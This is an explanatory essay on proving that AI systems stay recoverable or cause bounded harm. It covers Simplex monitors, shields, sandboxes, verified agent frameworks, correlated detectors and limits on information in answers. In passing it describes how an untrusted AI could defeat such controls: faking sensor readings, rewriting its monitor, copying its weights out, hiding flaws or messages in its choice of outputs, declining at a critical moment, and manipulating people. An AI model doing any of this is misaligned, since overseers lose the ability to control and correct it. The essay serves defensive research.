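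Suppose the battery's monitor reads the temperature once a minute. If it switches on the cooler immediately, the battery can heat by up to 2 °C while the cooler starts, so the recoverable set is every temperature up to 58 °C. If the monitor lets the AI continue, the battery can heat by up to 2 °C before the next check and by another 2 °C while the cooler starts. The AI may therefore continue only at or below 56 °C.

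| Temperature at the check | Monitor's action | Highest possible temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 56 °C | Lets the AI continue, then calls the cooler at the next check if necessary | 60 °C |
| 57 °C | Calls the cooler | 59 °C |
| 58 °C | Calls the cooler | 60 °C |
| 59 °C | Calls the cooler, but too late | 61 °C |

The last row never happens if the battery starts at or below 58 °C and the assumptions hold. The AI continues only when the temperature is at most 56 °C, so the temperature is at most 58 °C at the next check. When the temperature is between 56 °C and 58 °C, the monitor calls the cooler and the battery stays at or below 60 °C. Once the battery has cooled to 56 °C, the monitor can return control to the AI.

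More generally, suppose the battery heats by at most *r* degrees a minute, the monitor checks every Δ minutes, the cooler takes *d* minutes to start, and the thermometer is accurate to within *e* degrees. The AI may continue only if the thermometer reads at most 60 − *r*(Δ + *d*) − *e*. If the thermometer can be off by 0.5 °C, the threshold falls from 56 °C to 55.5 °C. If the thermometer is exact and the monitor checks every ten seconds, the threshold rises to about 57.7 °C.

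This argument holds regardless of how the AI works or what it is trying to do, provided the AI acts only through its charging orders. If the AI could rewrite the monitor, fake the temperature readings or switch off the cooler, the proof would no longer apply. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on their own hardware, but their concern is a controller that crashes a shared operating system, and it is much harder to keep out an AI that attacks the monitor on purpose.

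### Checking the backup plan during operation

For a complicated system, engineers may not know how to build a backup controller that they can verify in advance. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box version of Simplex removes this requirement by checking the backup's plans during operation. At each step:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup controller extends it into a plan that begins with the AI's command and should end in a situation where the system can safely remain.
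3. The monitor checks whether the whole plan is safe under every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it in place of the previous one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps what remains of the previous plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

For the battery, the plan might be to charge for one minute and then call the cooler. At 56 °C this plan leads to at most 60 °C, so the monitor accepts it. If the next reading is 57 °C, the same plan could lead to 61 °C, so the monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to call the cooler. The threshold is still 56 °C, but nobody had to calculate it in advance.

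The system stays safe whatever the AI and the backup controller propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is that the stored plan is safe at the start, and the monitor only ever replaces it with another safe plan.

A monitor that rejects every new plan would satisfy this theorem, just as a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the AI keeps control. The AI's commands must always leave recovery possible, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Real systems will usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the monitor will sometimes interrupt the AI when its commands are safe.

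They tested the method on simulated F-16 fighters that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, where without intervention they would collide in the middle. The backup was an adaptation of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The networks' designers had mainly considered encounters between two aircraft, so mistakes could reasonably be expected with more than two. The monitor required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

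| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused long detours. Black-box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes. When there were fifteen aircraft, they avoided each other by flying in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

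These results are impressive for a system in which neither controller is reliable, but they come from simulations. The monitor tested each F-16 plan by simulating it, which doesn't account for wind or sensor errors. In a separate experiment with seven simulated robots, the monitor calculated every position the robots might reach under such uncertainty, and this took about two milliseconds. However, the robots' equations of motion were much simpler than the aircraft's.

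The check could also be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation of a single F-16 ran about 55 times faster than real time. For fifteen aircraft, one processor could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. A plan that ends with every aircraft flying safely away from the others may well take longer than seven seconds. If the check ran out of time, the aircraft would follow their stored plan, which is safe but may not take them where they are meant to go.

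The first stored plan had the aircraft fly in circles forever. This is permanently safe in the model, which does not include fuel use. A real aircraft would eventually run out of fuel, so circling would only give a person time to intervene.

### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex gives the AI either full control or none, whereas a shield restricts its choices more gradually. In each state, the shield blocks any action after which recovery would no longer be guaranteed. Suppose the AI can charge the battery quickly, which heats it by up to 2 °C a minute, or slowly, which heats it by up to 1 °C a minute. At 56 °C the shield allows both. At 57 °C it allows only slow charging, since this leads to at most 58 °C, from which the cooler can still keep the battery within the limit. At 58 °C it activates the cooler.

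The shield lets the AI keep charging at 57 °C, where Simplex would have taken over. But designers usually compute a shield in advance from a simplified model with a finite number of states, and this quickly becomes impractical. The fifteen simulated F-16s have 240 variables in total, so even with only ten possible values for each, there would be 10^240 states.

Control barrier functions do not require listing the states. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and requires that *h* never fall faster than γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. For the battery, *h* could be 60 minus the temperature. If γ is 0.2 per minute, the battery may heat by 2 °C a minute at 50 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 55 °C, and not at all at 60 °C. The temperature can approach 60 °C but cannot pass it. When the AI's command would draw too much power, a filter substitutes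 the closest permitted command.

This example assumes the filter can reduce the heating immediately. If the filter had to rely on the cooler, which takes a minute to start, *h* would have to reach zero earlier, at or before the edge of the recoverable set. Finding a suitable function for a complicated system can therefore be as hard as finding its recoverable set.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to these methods, contrasts the gradual corrections of such filters with the sudden switch in Simplex. Gradual corrections seem better for an AI that is usually right, because they interfere less with its work. But the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the system can become unsafe if the problem has no solution at some step or the solver does badly. Black-box Simplex still has its stored plan then.

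### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Some fighter aircraft already have a recovery system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, Auto GCAS rolls it upright and pulls up. The pilot corresponds to the unverified controller, and the fixed roll and pull is the backup. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system took over.

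Auto GCAS has to act early enough for the aircraft to clear the ground, but if it acts too early it will interfere with deliberate low flying. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, therefore lists two requirements: the system must prevent ground collisions, and it should activate only when necessary to prevent one.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The laboratory credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it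 would save the US Air Force 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16. Both counts of pilots saved already exceed the forecast of 10 people, though they may include allied pilots.

The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, also claims that the system can prevent an estimated 98% of these crashes. The number of saves alone can't confirm this figure, because checking it also requires knowing how many aircraft hit the ground with the system installed and working. Still, the saves are good evidence that a simple backup can rescue a much more complicated controller, here a human pilot. The laboratory says the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it too.

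A backup can fail if something it depends on fails. Taiwan's F-16s didn't yet have Auto GCAS when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. An AI's backup has the same weakness if it uses the AI's sensors or runs on the same server.

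Unlike untrusted AI systems, pilots can also be assumed to want to avoid hitting the ground, so the designers could let them override the system, as Defence Blog notes. An operator who gave an untrusted AI the same override would lose the guarantee.

### Approval for short periods

Because the backup can take over at any time, the verifier can approve the AI system for a limited period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, rather than approve everything it will do over the next year. If the verifier can't approve another period before the current one ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

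Short periods are easier to verify because uncertainty grows with time. A battery that starts at 50 °C could reach 70 °C in ten minutes, so the verifier can't approve ten minutes of uninterrupted charging. But it can approve one minute and then measure the temperature again. If the battery actually heats by only 0.5 °C a minute, it reaches 56 °C after twelve minutes, and the verifier can still approve one more. With repeated approvals, the AI can charge the battery for thirteen minutes instead of the four that a single approval would have allowed.

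The verifier should approve an action only if the backup can still keep the system safe afterwards. At 58 °C, another minute of charging heats the battery to at most 60 °C, which is within the limit, so a verifier that checked only the next minute would approve it. But the battery might then be at 60 °C with the cooler still off, and no action could keep it within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off while the car is moving. Its backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state, for instance by steering it to the side of the road and stopping.

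Short approvals can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Each minute of charging at high temperature might shorten the battery's life slightly without breaking a rule. To prevent this, the verifier has to keep a running total of the wear and treat it as part of the system's state, with its own limit. That works for battery wear, but designers have to anticipate each kind of slow harm and find a way to measure it.

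### Why monitor a system that has a guarantee?

A guarantee about a physical system depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This would be a good objection if the guarantee were unconditional.

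Suppose an ageing battery heats by 3 °C a minute instead of 2 °C. The monitor reads 50 °C at one check and 53 °C at the next, which shows that the assumed limit of 2 °C is wrong. If the monitor calls the cooler immediately, the battery reaches at most 56 °C. A monitor that checked only the temperature would let the AI continue at 53 °C and 56 °C and call the cooler at 59 °C, so the battery could reach 62 °C.

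The monitor doesn't always detect a problem in time. If the battery starts to heat faster only after it reaches 56 °C, the next reading is 59 °C and the cooler starts too late. A thermometer also can't show that the cooler is broken before it's needed, so engineers would have to test the cooler regularly. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore partly right, because the word "guarantee" can make people too confident. A proof combined with a monitor still has gaps, but fewer than the proof alone.

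### Where recovery fails

A backup controller cannot undo an irreversible act, such as an AI deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. The monitor has to block unacceptable deletions before they happen, which requires a rule about which deletions the AI may carry out. Guaranteeing recovery is then no easier than ordinary verification. Designers can sometimes make such an act reversible. For example, the hospital could keep deleted records for thirty days so that staff have time to notice a mistake.

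Operators might not notice a problem in time. In the battery example, every minute of delay reduces the safety margin by 2 °C. If the thermometer showed the temperature from ten minutes ago, the AI could continue only at readings of 36 °C or below, and a battery that normally sits at 40 °C would never charge. A battery's operator can at least calculate the margin needed. If an AI inserts a subtle security flaw into a program, people may take months to find it, while an attacker may need only seconds to use it. A capable AI might also hide the flaw deliberately, so the operator can't estimate the delay from how long people take to find ordinary bugs.

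Copied data are even harder to recover. NIST's advice to plan for quick recovery from attacks makes sense for a server, which the operator can restore from a clean backup, but restoring it doesn't retrieve customer records that someone has already copied. Similarly, if an AI copies its own weights to a computer elsewhere, the operator's backup controller has no control over that computer. Dijkstra's ring recovers because every machine in it follows the rules, but nothing forces the copied AI to follow them. The monitor must therefore check data before they leave, which is difficult if the AI can hide information in messages that look harmless.

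Open-ended conversation is perhaps the worst case. A chatbot could fall back on refusing to answer, which is easy to implement but not always safe. Someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack needs to be told to call an ambulance. The monitor would also have to recognise when a conversation is about to become harmful, which depends on how the person will react to the next message. Nobody has a limit on human reactions comparable to 2 °C a minute, so nobody can calculate the recoverable set. A developer can use a second language model as the monitor, but nobody has verified that model either.

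Language models that write code are a better fit for recovery guarantees. The model can work on a copy of the software, and the operator can throw the copy away if something goes wrong. Many databases can undo a group of changes until the user commits them. These fallbacks are simple enough to verify, and they work however the model behaves inside the copy. They no longer help once the model has sent an email, paid an invoice or published code that other people have installed.

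## Limiting how much harm a failure can do

Where recovery is impossible, an operator can still try to prove in advance that a failure will stay rare, small or local.

### Probability, size and reach

A failure's probability is how often it happens, its size is how bad it is where it happens, and its reach is how many people, machines or files it affects. A limit on one of these does not guarantee a limit on the others.

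Suppose fire walls separate forty batteries, and each battery has a one in ten thousand chance of catching fire in any year. On average, the operator loses 0.004 batteries a year. Now suppose the batteries never catch fire on their own but share control software, and each year there is a one in ten thousand chance that a faulty update overheats and destroys all forty. The average loss is still 0.004 batteries a year, but the fire walls that would limit an ordinary fire to one battery can't keep the faulty update from destroying them all.

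The severity of a failure also need not match the number of people or transactions it affects. If an AI system deletes the only copy of one patient's allergy records, it affects one person, who may die. If a system can pay invoices of up to £100 each, every mistake is small, but ten thousand mistaken payments cost up to £1 million.

Limits on a failure's size and reach can hold even if the failure is certain to happen, so they are useful against attackers, who can make a rare failure common.

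### Disturbances with bounded effects

Control theory has a well-developed way to limit the size of a failure. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013) calls a system robust if bounded disturbances have bounded effects and the effects of an occasional disturbance fade. A disturbance is anything that breaks the designers' assumptions, such as sensor noise, a faulty communication channel or a software error.

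Suppose a battery normally sits at 40 °C, and every minute its cooling system removes half of any excess heat. A fault then adds 2 °C a minute. The excess is 2 °C after one minute, 3 °C after two and 3.5 °C after three, and it never passes 4 °C however long the fault lasts. When the fault ends, the excess halves every minute, so ten minutes later it is below 0.004 °C.

Rungger and Tabuada write the requirement as an inequality that must hold at every time *t*:

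O(*t*) ≤ max over *t*′ ≤ *t* of μ(γ(I(*t*′)), *t* − *t*′) + ρ

Here, I measures the disturbance and O measures how far the system is from its normal behaviour. The function γ converts the size of a disturbance into the size of its effect, and μ shrinks that effect over time. The constant ρ allows for a small deviation that never goes away.

For the battery, the inequality holds with ρ = 0 if γ multiplies the disturbance by four and μ shrinks the effect by a quarter each minute. The bound is then 8 °C, twice the true maximum. If μ shrinks the effect by only a tenth each minute, γ can multiply by 2.5, and the bound falls to 5 °C. The designer can prove a tighter limit on the effect's size by accepting a weaker claim about how quickly it fades.

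Dijkstra's self-stabilising systems are a special case of this definition. Some other definitions require only that the deviation be proportional to the disturbance, so a battery that stays 4 °C too warm forever after a single fault would satisfy them.

The inequality can hold even when the bound is too large to be safe, so the designer has to check the bound separately. The inequality also requires a useful measure of disturbances, which is hard to find for language. For example, removing the word "not" from an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse what an AI system does.

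An operator can avoid this problem by treating everything the AI does as the disturbance. If a fuse limits the charging power so that the AI can add at most 2 °C a minute, the battery stays within 4 °C of its normal temperature, even if the AI is trying to destroy it. This works only if the AI has no other way to affect the battery.

### Proven limits on what an agent can reach

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. Operators usually limit an agent's reach by running it in a sandbox, where it can see and use only what they have explicitly allowed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent system that confines some of its tools to one workspace and an approved list of web addresses. A sandbox's protection is incomplete if a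 tool can open an unrestricted command line, call a helper program outside the sandbox, or communicate through an unfiltered channel.

The software that enforces the sandbox can also have flaws. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give a program privileges it shouldn't have. The flaw went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has proved part of such software correct. A component called the Nitro Isolation Engine keeps the virtual machines on its cloud computers apart. Saidi, a vice president at AWS, reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof establishes that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. So far the proof covers the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work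 correctly. Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), which is generous because the proof covers only part of one component. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

Isolation stops an agent in one virtual machine from reading data in another, but it doesn't limit what the agent does through the channels it is allowed to use. For example, an agent with access to a company's email account can email every customer without leaving its sandbox.

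Moon and Varshney prove limits on those channels. They verified PocketFlow, a small agent framework, which is the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action at all. It has two parts, both of which a program called Dafny checked:

1. An abstract model of the framework never breaks the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests.
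2. The framework and the abstract model start in matching states, and every step the framework takes matches a step of the abstract model that leaves them in matching states again.

The framework therefore never breaks the policy either. This holds regardless of the AI's training, aims or intelligence, because the proof assumes nothing about them. Moon and Varshney compare the framework to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when the operators lose control.

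The guarantee depends on effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified framework. It also depends on the policy forbidding the right things, which Dafny can't confirm when it checks the proof. Language models wrote both the specification and the proof, in a process designed to avoid trivial specifications. The method also can't enforce some policies. For example, a framework can block payments above £100, but it can't check whether an email is truthful.

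*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes a similar assumption about agents whose requests go through a checking program called the Airlock. The agent must have no other way to change the world, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs. It must also be unable to influence a tool once the tool has started. This usually means running the agent in a sandbox with no network access, except perhaps to the company that hosts the model. That connection is a way out of the sandbox, so the operator has to trust the company.

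In 2026, AI agents reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents illustrate that a proof about a boundary offers protection only if operators deploy the boundary as the proof assumes.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security by importance. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that could benefit from work on both. Still, the order seems sensible, because an operator has to decide what an agent may do before anyone can prove that the agent stays within those limits.

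### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two detectors screen an agent's actions, and each misses 1% of the harmful ones. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 0.01% of harmful actions get past both. But the rates alone establish only that the figure is somewhere between 0 and 1%. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, each detector misses 100, and the result depends on how much these overlap:

| How the misses overlap | Actions that both detectors miss | Share of harmful actions |
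|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 1 on average | 0.01% |
| One detector misses 30% of what the other misses | 30 | 0.3% |
| Complete overlap | 100 | 1% |

If two detectors miss shares *a* and *b*, the share that both miss is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. If every detector misses 1%, the upper limit stays at 1% no matter how many detectors there are.

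Detectors trained on similar data are likely to miss the same harmful actions. An action that looks like routine maintenance, for example, may fool them all. Testers can measure directly how often all the detectors miss the same action, but by the 3/*n* rule they would need 30,000 harmful test actions without a joint miss to support the 0.01% figure. An attacker will also look for actions unlike those in the test.

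Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A persuasive explanation for a payment may convince two language models to approve it, but a daily spending limit would still apply because it doesn't depend on the explanation. The safeguards may still share a server, though, and a single crash could disable them all.

### Policies that rely on fallible detectors

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. A monitor intercepts each action and checks it against a policy written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. One rule might be that a copy of a sensitive file is also sensitive. Ordinary monitors need every fact to be true or false, but a personal-data detector can often give only a probability.

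Rounding these probabilities loses information. Suppose a detector gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% would let the agent send both to an outside service. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and emails it to another company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

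If these events are independent, A leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, so A leaks with probability 10%, and B is sensitive only when A doesn't leak, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. An operator who wants to block any email with a possible risk of 30% or more would let this one through if they assumed independence.

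The error can be much larger if the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. A tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, so if one run has a 10% risk of failure, the risk after two may still be 10%. Assuming independence would put it at 1%.

To find the exact worst case, the monitor would have to check all 2^*n* combinations of true and false for *n* facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This over-approximation may be higher than the true risk but is never lower.

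They tested the method on sequences of shell commands and on recorded agent runs, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. In most tests, all the actions it blocked exceeded the limit, and in the rest at least 98.3% did. On the shell commands, a simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky actions.

The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the shell commands and the agent runs. Praline, an earlier sound method, took one second for the shell commands and seven for the agent runs. On a set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software, however, the new method took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3.

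The monitor's perfect record at blocking risky actions follows from the theorem, so it is less impressive than it looks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues count an action as risky if its exact worst-case risk is above the limit, and any sound upper bound on that risk must also be above the limit. The experiments do provide evidence that the bound is usually tight, at least on problems with no more than twelve input facts and rules, the largest for which computing the exact answer was practical. They don't show how many real leaks the monitor would prevent, because the researchers generated the detectors' probabilities and the redaction tool's failure rates at random.

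Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. When two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 36% if they are independent, but 20% if they are always sensitive together. In one experiment, all the input files were positively correlated and the limit was 20%. Only 60.6% of the actions blocked by the simulation that assumed independence were over the limit, compared with 98.2% of those blocked by the new method, which could take the correlation into account.

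Without information about how the risks depend on each other, the bound becomes useless for long tasks. If an agent combines fifty files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 64% if the risks are independent, but it could be anything from 2% to 100% if they are not. A sound monitor has to assume 100% and block the action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can rise towards 100% in this way.

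The method also needs a rule for every command, which it won't have if the agent writes its own script. And it assumes that attackers can't influence when the detectors and redaction tools fail. That is a strong assumption, because the attackers the method is meant to stop can plant instructions in documents the agent reads, and could word a document so that the detector misses it.

### How much information an answer can carry

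An AI system can pass every check on its actions and still hide a message in which acceptable actions it chooses. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) discusses an example from a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. A program processes a customer's confidential data and sends a bill to the program's owner, who isn't allowed to see the data. The program can encode some of the data in the exact amount of the bill.

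If 1,024 answers would pass the check, the AI can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information through its choice among them. Some supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI propose to limit this by requiring a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then choose only between answering and declining, so each question releases at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no.

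Few practical tasks have only one right answer. If a plan sets a battery to fast or slow charging for each of 24 hours, and every combination is acceptable, the plan can carry 24 bits. The operator can often reduce the choice by requiring a standard form. The order of a list of ten items can carry almost 22 bits, but it carries none if the list must be alphabetical. The operator could similarly ask for the cheapest charging plan, with a rule for breaking ties. But the AI would then have to prove that no cheaper plan exists, which may be much harder than proving that a plan is safe.

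A limit on how much information the AI can release must cover everything that leaves the system. Even when a question has only one correct answer, that answer can have many proofs, and the AI could hide a message in its choice of proof, so the checker should discard the proof after checking it. If the AI can choose in which minute of an hour to answer, the timing can carry almost six more bits. Even at one bit per answer, a thousand answers can release 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists theoretical limits on hidden information in AI outputs as a research problem.

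### Small leaks and large harms

Limiting how much information each answer can carry works well against harms that require a lot of it. At ten bits per answer, a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would need 160 billion answers to smuggle out a copy of itself.

But some harms require very little information. Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how much information leaks doesn't generally limit the harm, because a program that reasons strategically can choose to leak the most damaging fact. A medical record may contain millions of bits, but one bit is enough to reveal whether the patient has a particular disease. The sender and receiver may not need to agree on a code if both can work out which fact matters most.

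According to Schroeder de Witt, a small leak implies limited harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains.

A yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit, so requiring unique answers can't satisfy the last condition for one. The other conditions seem unlikely to hold if the sender and receiver are both capable language models with similar training.

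One bit, such as whether an AI answers or declines, can also do harm without any hidden message. An AI that controls batteries on the electricity grid could answer correctly all year and then decline during an emergency. The operator can prepare by having a backup controller take over whenever the AI declines. A unique and correct answer may also be dangerous. A bank's payment system may have only one password, but proving that the password is correct doesn't make it safe to publish.

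To limit the harm from a single bit, the operator has to consider who receives it and what they can do with it. If a hospital's AI leaks a diagnosis to a program that can only book appointments, the worst result may be a badly chosen appointment. If that program can also send email, it could send the diagnosis to the patient's employer.

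## Which safety properties can be specified, and what recent proofs cover

A hospital can prove that its AI never sends email, because sending email consists of particular operations on a computer. It can't yet prove that the AI never harms a patient, mainly because nobody has defined mathematically what counts as harming one.

As a rough rule, a property is easy to specify if its terms already have exact meanings inside the machine, and hard if it depends on what people want, what they believe, or what would otherwise have happened to them. Hard properties usually have partial versions that are easier to specify, and the value of proving one depends on how much of the full property it leaves out.

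### Properties of software

Memory safety is the easiest safety property to specify because the same rule applies to every program, whatever its purpose. If a program is given a block of *n* bytes starting at address *b*, every address *a* it uses to access that block must satisfy *b* ≤ *a* < *b* + *n*, and it must not use the block after giving it back. This rule prevents many serious security flaws, because an attacker who can make a program write outside its block may be able to take control of the program. However, a memory-safe program can still produce wrong results, such as paying every employee twice.

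Access control is slightly harder to specify, because someone has to decide who may do what. The specification is a table of permitted actions, such as "nurses may read allergy records", and every action taken must be in the table. This does not prevent indirect access. If the AI may not read a patient's file but may ask a reporting program to summarise it, it can learn the contents using only permitted actions.

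Non-interference is a stronger property that also rules out indirect leaks. It requires that if two runs of the whole system differ only in the secret, everything the AI can see is identical in both. Any route that carries information from the patient's file to the AI, however indirect, violates this requirement. Non-interference is often too strict, though. A login page has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so what a visitor sees depends on the secret password. Designers then have to list the exceptions and judge how much of a leak is acceptable in each.

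### Physical limits and goals

A limit such as "the battery stays at or below 60 °C" is as easy to write as a rule about memory, but it concerns the world outside the computer, so proving it requires a world model. The limit also doesn't require the battery to be useful, so a controller that never charges it would comply.

Reach-avoid specifications add a goal. For example, the operator might require the battery to reach 90% charge within eight hours without overheating on the way:

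(temperature ≤ 60 °C) **U**[0, 8 h] (charge ≥ 90%)

This formula excludes the controller that never charges, but it doesn't constrain what happens after the battery reaches 90%. A controller could reach that target and then let the battery burn, so the operator has to add the temperature limit as a separate requirement that always applies.

If the heating is partly random, the operator can ask for at least a 99% chance of reaching the target safely. ARIA lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates for such claims. These are functions that give every state of the battery a score. In this example, the score is never negative, at most 1 at the start, and at least 100 in any overheated state. It must fall by at least 0.01 a minute on average until the battery reaches its target or overheats.

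The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow, and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100, because a higher chance would make the average holding more than £1. The battery therefore has at most a 1% chance of overheating before it reaches its target. It also can't stay short of the target forever, because the score starts at 1 and falls by an average of 0.01 a minute, which would use it up in 100 minutes.

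Finding such a function for a complicated system is hard, but an AI can search for one, and the function may itself be a neural network. The certificate still does not cover outcomes that the specification leaves out, such as noise that keeps the neighbours awake.

### Harm relative to doing nothing

For harm in general, the 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis suggests a cap on how likely harm may be, compared with a "do-nothing counterfactual" in which the AI takes no action. One way to write this is

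P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is the extra risk that people are willing to accept.

Suppose a hospital's AI adjusts drug doses for patients who have a 3% chance of dying if it does nothing and a 1% chance if it acts. The difference is −2 percentage points, so the AI passes even if ε is zero. Comparing with inaction is better here than setting a fixed limit of 0.5% on the probability of death, which would reject the AI and leave the patients with a 3% risk.

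However, the comparison can conceal harm that the AI causes. Out of 100 such patients, the AI might save two of the three who would have died and kill nobody, or it might save all three and kill one who would have lived. Both cases match the figures of 3% and 1%. A trial that measures only those two rates can't distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the AI's intervention. The share of all patients who would have lived without the AI but die because of it could be anything from 0 to 1%. These are the same Fréchet bounds that apply to detectors with unknown overlap.

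"Do nothing" also becomes ambiguous once people rely on the AI. Suppose the hospital dismisses its pharmacists, and the risk of death without the AI rises to 10%. An AI that kills 9% of patients would then pass. The hospital could prevent this by using its standard of care from before it installed the AI as the baseline, but its model would have to describe how the hospital used to operate.

The formula also assumes a list of harmful outcomes. Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A machine could instead prove that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which would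 be useful but wouldn't protect against pathogens missing from the list.

ARIA treats part of this as a social problem. In its thesis, it calls for ways to let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risks and to combine their preferences when they disagree. Such a process could settle the value of ε for the hospital. I doubt it could produce a complete list of harms, because people often recognise a harm only after it has happened.

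### Deception and manipulation

Deception is even harder to specify. A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead someone. To specify lying for an AI system, engineers would need a mathematical account of what the system believes, what its sentences mean and what it is trying to achieve. There is no accepted account of any of these for a language model.

In structured settings, a verifier can check a partial specification of honesty without determining what the AI believes. For example, the specification could require any battery temperature the AI reports to match the thermometer's log to within 0.5 °C. This rule catches false reports, whether the AI was lying or mistaken. It misses true but misleading reports, such as "every working thermometer reads below 60 °C" when the thermometer on the hottest battery has failed. The operator could also require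 the AI to report failed thermometers, but there will always be other relevant facts it could leave out.

An AI can manipulate someone without saying anything false. It might get a lonely customer to buy something by pretending to be hurt, or by waiting until the customer is tired. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how it affects the customer and on which kinds of influence are legitimate, and people disagree about that. A rule that the AI must not change anyone's beliefs would forbid teaching. Banning specific techniques, such as inventing deadlines or claiming to be human, would catch only those techniques, and only if a classifier can recognise them in ordinary language.

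The safety properties that are hardest to specify are the ones people worry about most in a capable AI system. Partial specifications of these properties are most useful when they restrict a structured action, such as filling in a temperature field or making a payment, rather than when they are used to judge a conversation.

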